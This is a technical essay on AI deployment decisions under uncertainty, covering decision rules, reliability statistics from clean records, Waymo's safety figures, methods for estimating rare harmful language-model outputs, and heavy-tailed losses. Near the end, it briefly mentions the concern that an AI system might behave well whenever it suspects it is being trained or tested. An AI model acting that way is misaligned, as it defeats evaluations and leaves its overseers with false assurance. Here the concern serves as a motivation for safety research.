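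The objection is correct for maxmin. Each of the three payoffs is lowest when p is at the top of its range, so a maxmin company behaves just like a Bayesian who is certain that p equals the top. It chooses Safeguard if the top is 0.06 and withholds if the top is 0.08, regardless of the evidence about the rest of the range. Similarly, α-maxmin gives the same choices as a prior with a mean of 0.1 × α, so choosing α amounts to choosing a mean.

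Minimax regret also needs a range, but it is far less sensitive to the range than maxmin is. If the bottom of the range stays at 0, the company releases when the top is below about 0.7%, withholds when it is above 17%, and uses the safeguard anywhere between. A team that can't decide whether the top is 5% or 15% would use the safeguard either way, but under maxmin it would have to settle the question because the choice changes at 7%.

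The range contains a probability judgement, but often a weaker one than a prior demands. People with very different opinions might all accept that p is "surely below 15%", and a record might one day refute that claim, whereas a prior with a mean of 0.002 requires a much stronger judgement. Every rule needs some judgement about p. If p may be anywhere from 0 to 1, the company should withhold under both maxmin and minimax regret, and the same would be true of almost any product that could conceivably cause a large loss.

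### Maximin in regulation

The legal scholar Sunstein asks when regulators should follow maximin (another name for maxmin) and eliminate the worst case. He starts from three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little for gains above what the cautious option secures, and the other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept. Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and illustrated it with a choice between two options. Option A gives you $100 or gets you shot, and option B gives you $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take B.

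An obvious objection to maximin is that it is trivial, because anyone would give up $50 to avoid the chance of being shot. But real precautions tend to be expensive, and Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases of artificial intelligence would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Economists make the more technical objection that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein thinks this is wrong when the probabilities really are unknown, because the objection depends on odds that nobody has. The objection is stronger when the uncertainty is bounded, as it is for the company. A regulator who knows that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05% would be foolish to act as if disaster were certain.

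Bounds sometimes make a rule for choosing unnecessary. If a new technology has costs of $500 million and benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban is a mistake because even the lowest estimate of the benefits exceeds the costs. Sunstein also believes that pure ignorance of probabilities is rare in regulation, though he sees no basis for assigning a probability to AI doing horrific harm in the next 50 years.

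Another reason for caution about maximin is that earlier writers applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein finds that those examples now look badly out of date. Budgets are also limited, so a society that spends whatever it takes to remove one hazard of unknown probability may have nothing left for a very bad hazard that has a 90% chance of happening.

Sunstein ends up asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternative's worst case, and how much one loses by avoiding it. A regulator can often answer both questions roughly without any probabilities. Suppose that allowing a technology would at best bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst cost $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, but if a loss of $10 million is not very serious, Sunstein would consider allowing it. Where the worst case is a catastrophe of unknown probability and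 waiting for more evidence is imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, even if some turn out to be excessive.

In the deployment example, his questions distinguish two steps that maxmin treats alike. Moving from Release to Safeguard improves the worst expected payoff from −90 to −3 and lowers the expected payoff by at most 3, so there is a good case for it even if nothing is known about where p lies within its range. Moving from Safeguard to Withhold improves the worst case by only 3 and may lower the expected payoff by 7. To take that second step, a company or regulator needs a better reason than the worst case, such as evidence that p is probably above 0.07.

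## What a short or empty record says about frequency

The most direct evidence about p is the system's own record. Suppose the company has run 30 copies of its system in year-long trials, without the safeguard, and none of them caused a harmful event. Suppose also that the 30 system-years are independent, meaning that one copy's outcome doesn't change the probability of another's. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that doubts about independence eventually undermine the confidence a clean record gives. Given this record and assuming independence, how small must p be?

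### The rule of three

If p is the same every year, the chance of n clean system-years is (1 − p)^n. A long clean record is unlikely when p is large, so a statistician can look for the value of p at which the record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and they call the resulting value of p a 95% upper bound. For 30 years without a harmful event, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.1, and the exact equation gives 0.095.

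This bound is too high to be of much use to the company. Safeguard beats Withhold only when p is below 0.07, so 30 clean years don't rule out the values at which the company should withhold. Getting the bound below 0.07 would take 42 clean years, and getting it down to 1/300, where Release becomes the best choice, would take about 900. With 30 copies running, 900 system-years take three decades, and the company will have replaced the model long before then.

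The bound is also easy to misread. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a record without failures would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 0.095. Suppose that 99 in 100 systems of this type have a p of 0.2 and the rest are harmless. Few of the harmful ones would go 30 years without a failure, but they are so common that a system with a clean record still has an 11% chance of being one.

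### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this reasoning in AI is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. According to Fortune (2016), no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles when the report came out. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

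Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It has almost certainly passed 275 million since, because its Phoenix fleet alone added more than 20 million miles in the first half of the year. But *Data*, a 2026 article on Tucson.com, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo was probably not to blame, but the human death rate includes deaths whoever was at fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. After one death, the 95% upper bound is about 4.74/n instead of 3/n, and the distance needed rises from 275 million to 435 million miles.

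The evidence about less extreme outcomes is much stronger because they are more common. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. But concluding that deaths have fallen as much requires assuming that they fall in proportion to serious injuries.

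An independent study of Waymo by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, counting only crashes serious enough that people would usually report them. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the driving conditions were not quite the same. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

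The researchers could calculate these rates only because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. Other operators aren't required to publish theirs, so for them the exposure E is missing, as it is for most AI products. Waymo also drove most of its miles while carrying paying passengers, so its record doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock, who asked what a developer can show before release.

### Priors for an event nobody has seen

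A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution for p and updates it with the record. For a probability, the convenient choice is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. After n clean years, the mean of the updated distribution, called the posterior mean, is

a / (a + b + n)

The company still needs only the mean to compare its options. The uniform prior, which treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has a = b = 1. After 30 clean years, it gives a posterior mean of 1/32, or about 0.031. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = 1/2 and puts more weight near 0 and 1. It gives a posterior mean of 0.5/31, or about 0.016, for the same record.

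Safeguard is the better choice under both figures. Its expected payoff is 3.9 under the first and 5.4 under the second, while Release has a large expected loss under either. But both priors are meant to express ignorance, and one gives an estimate nearly twice the other. The company would also switch to Release at different times, after about 300 clean years with the uniform prior and about 150 with Jeffreys'.

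Neither prior really represents ignorance. Both have a mean of 0.5 before the trials, so a company that adopted either would think its system as likely as not to cause a harmful event within a year, and nobody would run trials of such a system. The uniform prior gives p only a 0.3% chance of being below 1/300, and Jeffreys' prior gives it 3.7%. Zhao and colleagues object to this practice in general, because someone who has to supply a complete prior ends up adding assumptions they can't defend. These assumptions do little harm when there are plenty of failures to learn from, but they strongly affect the answer when there are none.

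### The worst prior that fits what one believes

Researchers at City, University of London developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic answer.

In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether someone fairly confident of a strong reliability claim can ever treat a weaker one as certain. They trace the idea to the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Its emergency shutdown software originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and after a review of the whole plant the regulators accepted one in 1,000, partly, it seems, because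 of this reasoning. Before any testing, the reasoning almost never holds, because the assessor would have to be 99.91% confident of the stronger claim, but a clean record makes it much easier to justify.

Suppose the company is 90% sure that p is at most 0.001 and will say nothing more. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. Bishop and colleagues proved that the one with the highest posterior mean after a clean record puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.001 and the other 10% at a single higher value z. The posterior mean is then

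[0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × z × (1 − z)^n] / [0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × (1 − z)^n]

and z is whatever value makes this largest. Before the trials, the worst z is 1 and the mean is 0.101, so the company withholds. After 30 clean years, a z of 1 is impossible and a z of 0.5 is barely credible, while a z of 0.002 would do little damage. The worst value is about 0.034, and it gives a mean of about 0.0023. Release then has an expected payoff of 7.7 and Safeguard has one of 6.8.

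So Release is now the better choice under every prior that fits the company's belief, and it meets even the strict standard of objective rationality from the previous section. The method is a form of maxmin, but it avoids the problem that made trials worthless in that section, because it excludes a prior that assigns probability 1 to p = 0.1, which doesn't fit the stated belief.

| Method | Value of p before trials | Value after 30 clean years | Choice after 30 years | Clean years needed for Release |
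|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound, treated as the true p | None | 0.095 | Withhold | About 900 |
| Uniform prior, mean | 0.5 | 0.031 | Safeguard | About 300 |
| Jeffreys prior, mean | 0.5 | 0.016 | Safeguard | About 150 |
| 80% sure that p ≤ 0.001, worst mean | 0.201 | 0.0038 | Safeguard | 36 |
| 90% sure that p ≤ 0.001, worst mean | 0.101 | 0.0023 | Release | 17 |

The 30 clean years are only weak evidence that p is below 1/300. In the worst case, they raise the company's confidence in that from 90% to just 90.6%, because a p just above 1/300 would usually produce 30 clean years too. But they do make very large values of p implausible, and those values accounted for nearly all of the expected loss. A company that maximises expected payoff can therefore release, while a regulator who wants 95% confidence that p is below 1/300 has to wait for about 320 clean years.

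The worst prior therefore depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one measure to calculate another leads to optimistic errors. If the company used the prior that is worst for the mean to calculate its confidence that p is below 1/300, it would get 96% instead of 90.6%.

The method can also be too pessimistic. The worst-case mean never falls below the value in the original belief, however long the clean record is, so a company that is sure only that p is at most 0.005 can never justify Release this way. Bishop and colleagues show that this limit disappears if the assessor gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. Giving it that probability may be reasonable for a simple shutdown circuit, but it's hard to defend for a large language model.

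### What could justify the 90%

The conclusion of this argument depends mostly on the stated belief. With 30 clean years, the company should release if it is more than about 83% sure that p is at most 0.001, and use the safeguard if it is less sure. The decision therefore changes if the company is 90% sure rather than 80%, and nothing in the record helps it choose between those two figures.

Zhao and colleagues suggest some sources for such confidence. The best is the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that later proved as safe as their makers had claimed. Another is a safety subsystem simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. In the deployment example, though, such a subsystem would be the safeguard, so confidence based on it would be a reason to choose Safeguard, not to release the system without it.

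Suppose the company wanted to use past claims to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of claims like its own are true. It would need 29 earlier claims, all correct, by the same calculation as in the rule of three. Checking a single claim that p is at most 0.001 takes about 3,000 system-years without a harmful event. No AI developer is likely to have such a record for models it replaces every few months.

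Industries with far longer records than AI's still make serious mistakes about safety. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough safety assessments proved badly wrong. Suppose an aircraft's makers claim a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion flights. If the claim has a 99% chance of being right, and the rate could be as high as one in a thousand if it is wrong, the chance of disaster on the next flight is up to about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the 1% chance of error, so claiming an even lower failure rate with the same confidence would barely reduce it. The same paper calls for companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. *Undependable dependability claims, and the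 regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) says that expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong". Until someone does such a study for AI, a company's 90% confidence in its own safety claim mostly reflects how sure the company is of itself.

### New versions and staged releases

A record without deaths is evidence about the software version that produced it, and how much it counts for a later version depends on how sure the maker is that the later version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car maker that is 90% sure its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. By their method, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million by the rule of three. If the maker were only 10% sure, it would need 476 million. If the maker then updates the software and is certain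 that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If it is 99% sure, the new version must drive another 19 million miles without a death, and if it is 80% sure, another 170 million.

The last figure is odd, because the old version needed only 69 million miles from the start. The difference arises because the maker had a strong belief about the old version itself, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. More driving by the old version doesn't solve this problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit when a vehicle moves to a new environment. In its example, 200 clean test scenarios in the new environment alone give a confidence of 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old environment raises this to about 90%, where it levels off. AI developers who want to reuse an old model's record therefore need good evidence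 that the update did no harm, which may be harder to get than a new record.

When the record is short, a common approach is to release in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works for aircraft. Test flights before certification can't show that a new type will fly safely for its whole life, but they may be enough to show this for the first six months and the few aircraft then in service. Those months add to the record, which then supports the next six months with a larger fleet. At each stage, the operator needs the probability of completing it without a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) works out worst cases for that probability.

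Safeguard is the company's obvious first stage, but it makes the frequency of harmful events harder to estimate. If the safeguard stops nine in ten harmful events, 30 years without harm show only that p/10 is below 0.095, so p could be as high as 0.95. The company can avoid this problem by logging every event the safeguard stops. Each year then provides as much information about p as a year without the safeguard, at a tenth of the risk.

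However, the log has to be detailed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car and can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. They show that records that don't distinguish these two failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the records cautiously. The failures are hard to tell apart because an intervention changes what happens next. If the car brakes and doesn't crash, someone has to work out whether it would have crashed otherwise.

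### Events of a kind not yet seen

All of these methods estimate how often harmful events occur, without asking whether the next one will resemble anything in the record. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate that in 1953, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose that n events have occurred and that f₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a new kind is

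f₁ / n

We can see why by imagining, for each event in the record, that it came last. It would have been a surprise only if the record contained no other event of its kind, which is true of f₁ of the n events.

Suppose an operator with 8,000 system-years of experience has recorded 40 harmful events, 12 of which are each the only one of its kind. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 12/40, or 30%. Since the overall frequency is 40/8,000 per system-year, events of new kinds should occur at a rate of about 12/8,000, or 0.0015 per system-year. An operator who assessed only the known kinds would leave out about 30% of the overall frequency.

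The estimate depends on which events are recorded and how the operator sorts them. Finer categories produce more one-off events and a higher estimate. OpenAI's 19 published cases favour new mechanisms over repeats, so they would inflate the estimate. The AI Incident Database would do the same wherever it files near-identical events as one incident. The formula also leaves out how much harm a new kind of event might do. With no events it becomes 0/0, so it gives no estimate for the company with 30 clean years.

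### Measuring rare behaviour before release

A developer can put queries to a language model much faster than it can accumulate system-years, but even that may be too slow. If the company's system answers a million queries a year, and each is a separate chance of a harmful event, p is below 1/300 only if the chance per query is below about 3 in a billion. By the rule of three, the company would need about 900 million test queries without a harmful event to show this. Two recent methods try to learn more from each query.

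Both methods use the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce many harmless answers and then a harmful one. Each query therefore has its own probability q of a harmful answer, and asking it once usually reveals little about q. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, whose method comes second below, asked five models 313 harmful queries. One model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each once with its most likely words. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each query, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the queries.

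In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate q for each test query and extrapolate from the highest values, because a few queries often account for most of the risk. They use extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest looks like. They assume the Gumbel shape and convert each q to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q). If the assumption holds, plotting the score that one query in n exceeds against ln n gives a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

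Suppose that one test query in 100 has a q above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a q above one in 10,000. −ln q then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, −ln q falls by a third of its current value each time the share of queries shrinks tenfold. One query in 10,000 should therefore have a q above 0.002, and one in 100,000 a q above 0.017. A tester who asked 1,000 such queries once each would probably see no harmful answer.

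When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In a wider set of tests, which forecast the highest q among the later queries, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the true figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give developers a false sense of security.

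This is impressive for behaviour that may never have appeared in testing, but coarse for a decision like the company's. A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten either way covers a hundredfold range, but Safeguard is the best choice over only a 21-fold range. Jones and colleagues tested the method only on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Popular models answer billions of queries a day, so a developer would have to extrapolate much further than anyone has tested.

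Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address an earlier step, which is measuring q for a single query when it is very small. They use importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. Instead of sampling from the model under test, they sample from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference. If the first model gives an answer x with probability P(x) and the second gives it with probability Q(x), the estimate from k answers is

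q ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose that harmful answers have a chance of 1 in 10,000 under the first model and 1 in 10 under the second, and that the ratio P/Q is the same for all of them. In 500 answers from the second model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts for 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50/1,000/500, or 1 in 10,000. Someone who took 500 answers from the first model would have a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful.

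In tests by Angell and colleagues, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the tester needs access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. Another language model decides which answers are harmful, and it makes mistakes. The second model must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the first might give, and if it rarely produces some of them, the estimate will usually be too low. The tests covered single questions and answers, not agents that work for hours.

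Both methods need the test queries to resemble the ones that people will send after release. Jones and colleagues assume that the two come from the same distribution. They suggest using past queries or a small trial release for testing, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model. Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk from unseen queries, and did so accurately, but they had randomly split one collection of queries into a test set and a deployment set, which guarantees that the two are alike.

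They had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and q often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A developer who tested only the first wording would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 300 million. More samples of that wording would not have helped, because the estimate could already have been accurate for that wording.

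Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of rare failures from the structure of the network, without having to find a query that triggers one. In the paper's experiments, this approach had not yet done better than importance sampling. The center is pursuing it because an intelligent system might behave well whenever it suspects it is in training. A developer could then test the system on exact copies of real queries and still get a clean record that shows little about its behaviour after release.

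## When a few large events dominate the total harm

The deployment example fixes the loss from a harmful event at $1 billion, so only the probability p is uncertain. Real losses vary, and for some hazards one event can cost more than all the others combined. Even a long record of such events may therefore give a poor estimate of the average loss.

### Thin and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers very large values. In a thin tail, the chance of a loss above x falls at least exponentially as x grows. In a heavy tail it falls so slowly that very large losses can dominate the total. The standard example is a power law,

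P(X > x) = (m/x)^a for x above m

where m is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail exponent. Each time x doubles, the chance falls by a factor of 2^a, however large x already is. A smaller a means a heavier tail, and if a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite.

The table compares a thin tail with three power laws. The smallest loss is $1 million in every column.

| | Exponential | a = 2 | a = 1.5 | a = 0.5 |
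|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $2 million | $2 million | $3 million | Infinite |
| Chance of a loss above $10 million | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 3 |
| Chance of a loss above $100 million | 1 in 10⁴³ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of a loss above $1 billion | 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 32 |
| Share of the total from the largest 1% of events | 3% | 10% | 22% | Nears 100% in a long record |

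The first two columns have the same average, but a loss above $100 million is practically impossible in one and rare but possible in the other. With a = 0.5, the total of a long record averages only about twice its largest loss.

An operator who averages past losses can badly misestimate the true average when the tail is heavy. Suppose a is 1.1 and the smallest loss is again $1 million, which makes the true average $11 million. The largest 1% of events account for 66% of that average. A record of 100 events has a 37% chance of containing no event that large. The losses in such a record average about $3.8 million, and nothing in it would look wrong. If the next event then costs $1 billion, the average rises to nearly $14 million.

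When the tail is heavy, more data reduces the error in the average very slowly. Halving the typical error takes four times as many events with a thin tail, but about 2,000 times as many with a tail exponent a of 1.1. If a is below 1, the average never settles on a fixed value, because new record-sized events keep pushing it up.

### How the cap decides the answer

No real loss is infinite. A company can't lose more than it owns, a contract may limit what it has to pay, and even the worst catastrophe can destroy only what exists. So it seems reasonable to cap the loss at some amount L and calculate the average with the cap in place. The average of a positive quantity is the sum, over every level x, of the chance of exceeding x, which gives

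E[min(X, L)] = ∫₀ᴸ P(X > x) dx = m + m^a × (L^(1−a) − m^(1−a)) / (1 − a)

The first m appears because every loss exceeds every level below m. If a is below 1 and L is much larger than m, the term with L^(1−a) is much larger than the others, so the expected loss grows roughly in proportion to L^(1−a). Raising the cap L tenfold multiplies the expected loss by about 3.2 when a = 0.5 and by about 6.3 when a = 0.2.

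In this version of the deployment example, the loss follows a power law with a = 0.5 and a smallest loss of $25 million, instead of being fixed. The safeguard still stops nine in ten harmful events.

| Cap on the loss | Expected loss per event, in millions | Release is best for p below | Withhold is best for p above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 975 | 0.0034 | 0.072 |
| $100 billion | 3,137 | 0.0011 | 0.022 |
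| $1 trillion | 9,975 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |

With the lowest cap, the example is almost unchanged. But at p = 0.01, the company should use the safeguard under the first two caps and withhold the system under the third. A company with $10 billion in assets and a regulator who counts everyone's losses could therefore agree on all the evidence and still make different choices.

The cap also matters when the uncapped average is finite. With an exponent of 1.1, capping losses at a thousand times the smallest loss gives an average that is 54% of the uncapped one, and capping them at a million times gives 77%. An analyst who is unsure which exponent to use could include all the candidates in an ambiguity set, but the one with the heaviest tail would then usually determine the worst case.

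### Extrapolating from the largest losses

Extreme value theory, which Jones and colleagues used to forecast rare answers from language models, also offers a way to estimate a. Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025) applied it in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* to losses from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union from 1980 to 2023. The largest 5% of these losses made up 64% of the total, and the smallest 75% made up 7%.

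Their method, peaks over threshold, starts by picking a high threshold t and discarding every loss below it. The analyst then studies only how far the remaining losses exceed t. For most of the distributions that statisticians use, this excess approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution once t is high enough:

P(Y − t > y, given Y > t) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale and γ sets the shape. If γ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent a = 1/γ. If γ is 0, the tail is exponential, and if γ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. This form is useful because the analyst needs only two numbers to describe the tail, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

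The threshold must be high enough to exclude ordinary losses that don't follow the formula, but low enough to leave sufficient data for an estimate. Analysts therefore try many thresholds and look for a range in which the estimate of γ hardly changes. Pacifici and colleagues tried keeping the largest 10 to 200 of their 2,341 daily losses and settled on 118, which put t at €1.34 billion. They estimated γ at 0.4, with a 95% range from 0.17 to 0.68. The tail exponent is therefore about 2.5, but it could be as low as 1.5 or as high as 5.9.

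The last step is to extend the fitted curve beyond the data. An estimated one loss in 2,000 exceeds about €27 billion, with a range from €16 billion to €53 billion. For a loss above that level, the 95% range for its size is €161 billion wide. The method passed a small test, but the forecast range was so wide that passing wasn't hard. It ran from roughly €4 billion to €33 billion for an extreme loss in 2024, and early estimates for that year's two big floods, $5 billion and $11 billion, fell inside it.

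AI developers have far fewer large losses to work with. The standard error of γ is roughly (1 + γ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With 20 such losses and an estimated γ of 0.4, the 95% range runs from about −0.2 to 1.0. That range includes both distributions with a largest possible loss and distributions whose average loss is infinite.

Even with plenty of data, the extrapolation depends on assumptions that can't be tested against the data. The formula is exact only in the limit, and the curve may change shape beyond the largest observed losses even if the estimate is stable among them. The analyst must also assume that future extremes will come from the same process as past ones. Suppose that one event in 10,000 has a cause nobody has seen and costs €5 trillion. Such events would add €500 million to the average loss, yet a record of 2,341 events has a 79% chance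 of containing none. Pacifici and colleagues treat their losses as nearly independent, and their basic model assumes that extremes are equally frequent throughout the period. The second assumption failed when they tested it, so they also fitted a model in which the frequency changes over time.

Theory gives reason to expect heavy-tailed losses from AI only under certain assumptions. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers a system that is safe until some parameter, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, passes a critical value. The system then jumps to a harmful state. If the loss grows as the square of the overshoot, and the overshoot follows a power law with exponent 3, the loss follows a power law with exponent 1.5. But if the overshoot has an exponential tail, the loss doesn't follow a power law. Perrier offers no data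 on overshoots or losses.

### The dismal theorem

A well-known argument about heavy tails and policy comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) examined what happens to cost-benefit analysis when the harm from a catastrophe has no known limit and people must learn its probability from limited data.

The model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries away. C is future consumption after all damage, on a scale where today's consumption is 1. Weitzman asks how much people should give up today to have one more unit of consumption for certain in the future. That depends on the average value of an extra unit across all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The argument has four premises.

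1. People are averse to risk at every level of consumption. In the standard version, an extra unit is worth C^(−η), and Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value of η. Halving consumption then makes an extra unit worth four times as much.
2. Nobody knows the spread s of the logarithm of C. People learn about it from n observations, where n may be large but is finite.
3. Before any observations, people give each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k). Large spreads can be very unlikely, but their weight never falls as fast as an exponential.
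4. Nobody can set a firm floor under C.

Premises 2 and 3 produce a heavy tail even if the tail would be thin for someone who knew s. If the logarithm of C has a normal distribution for each value of s, averaging over the possible values of s gives a Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail. The probability density at log C = −z then falls like z^(−(n+k)) for large z, while by premise 1 an extra unit of consumption there is worth e^(ηz). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. Collecting more data only moves the point where the exponential overtakes the power to a larger z.

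Weitzman avoids the conclusion that people should give up everything by putting a floor under C, which depends on how much consumption society would sacrifice to reduce the risk of its own destruction. A typical figure for the value of one person's life, about 100 times yearly consumption, gives a floor of 1% of today's consumption, and a figure of 1,000 times gives a floor of 0.1%. Nobody knows the right figure for a civilisation, and the dismal theorem is that the amount people should give up today grows without limit as this figure rises, however much data they have.

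William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the premises are too strong. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that the choice of distribution matters but found that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of cases. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he illustrated the problem with premise 1 by supposing that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even for a 1 in 10^1,000,000 chance of an impact. No society would do this, so Nordhaus concluded that near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely so.

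The theorem's arithmetic supports this reply. With n + k = 20 and η = 2, the probability density multiplied by the value of an extra unit of consumption shrinks as consumption falls to about 1/22,000 of today's level, and starts to grow only below that. The infinity therefore comes entirely from levels of consumption at which nobody could be alive.

Nordhaus also tries to bound the hazard itself, using ice cores that cover 400,000 years to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that a limit on temperature doesn't limit harm. Under the usual damage formulas, people have something left to consume at any temperature, even one they couldn't survive. The problem returns if consumption reaches zero at some possible temperature.

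Economic history provides a third line of evidence. Nordhaus measured falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found a tail exponent of about 4.2. The average value of an extra unit is infinite only if η is at least as large as the exponent. (Nordhaus's own condition adds one, but he estimates the exponents from the cumulative distribution, for which the threshold is the exponent itself.) An η of 2 is well below 4.2, but the margin is much smaller for falls of more than 70%, where the exponent was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. The most extreme observations all came from Liberia.

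Millner also questions premise 3. Maximum entropy, another standard way to represent ignorance, gives s an exponential prior, which makes the tail of C thin. As with the uniform and Jeffreys priors in the previous section, two ways of representing ignorance lead to very different answers.

Other critics accepted the infinity but denied that it matters for policy. They argued that an infinite value for the first unit saved means only that people should save something. Once they have, future consumption can't fall to zero, and the value of further saving is finite. Millner confirms the mathematics but points out that the result depends on the savings being certain to reach the future. If some chance of catastrophe remains however much people spend, the value of further saving can still be infinite.

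Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, grants that nobody would pay an infinite amount, and that an economist can easily remove the infinity by bounding the losses or cutting off the tail. He replies that the result is then a large finite number that depends on where the economist put the bound. The cap L has the same difficulty.

An infinite expected loss doesn't justify spending everything on preventing one catastrophe. It would also be useless as advice, because a society may face several such catastrophes at once (Nordhaus mentions asteroids and "robotic enslavement"). But putting a bound on the loss doesn't make a cost-benefit analysis reliable unless there is independent evidence for the bound.

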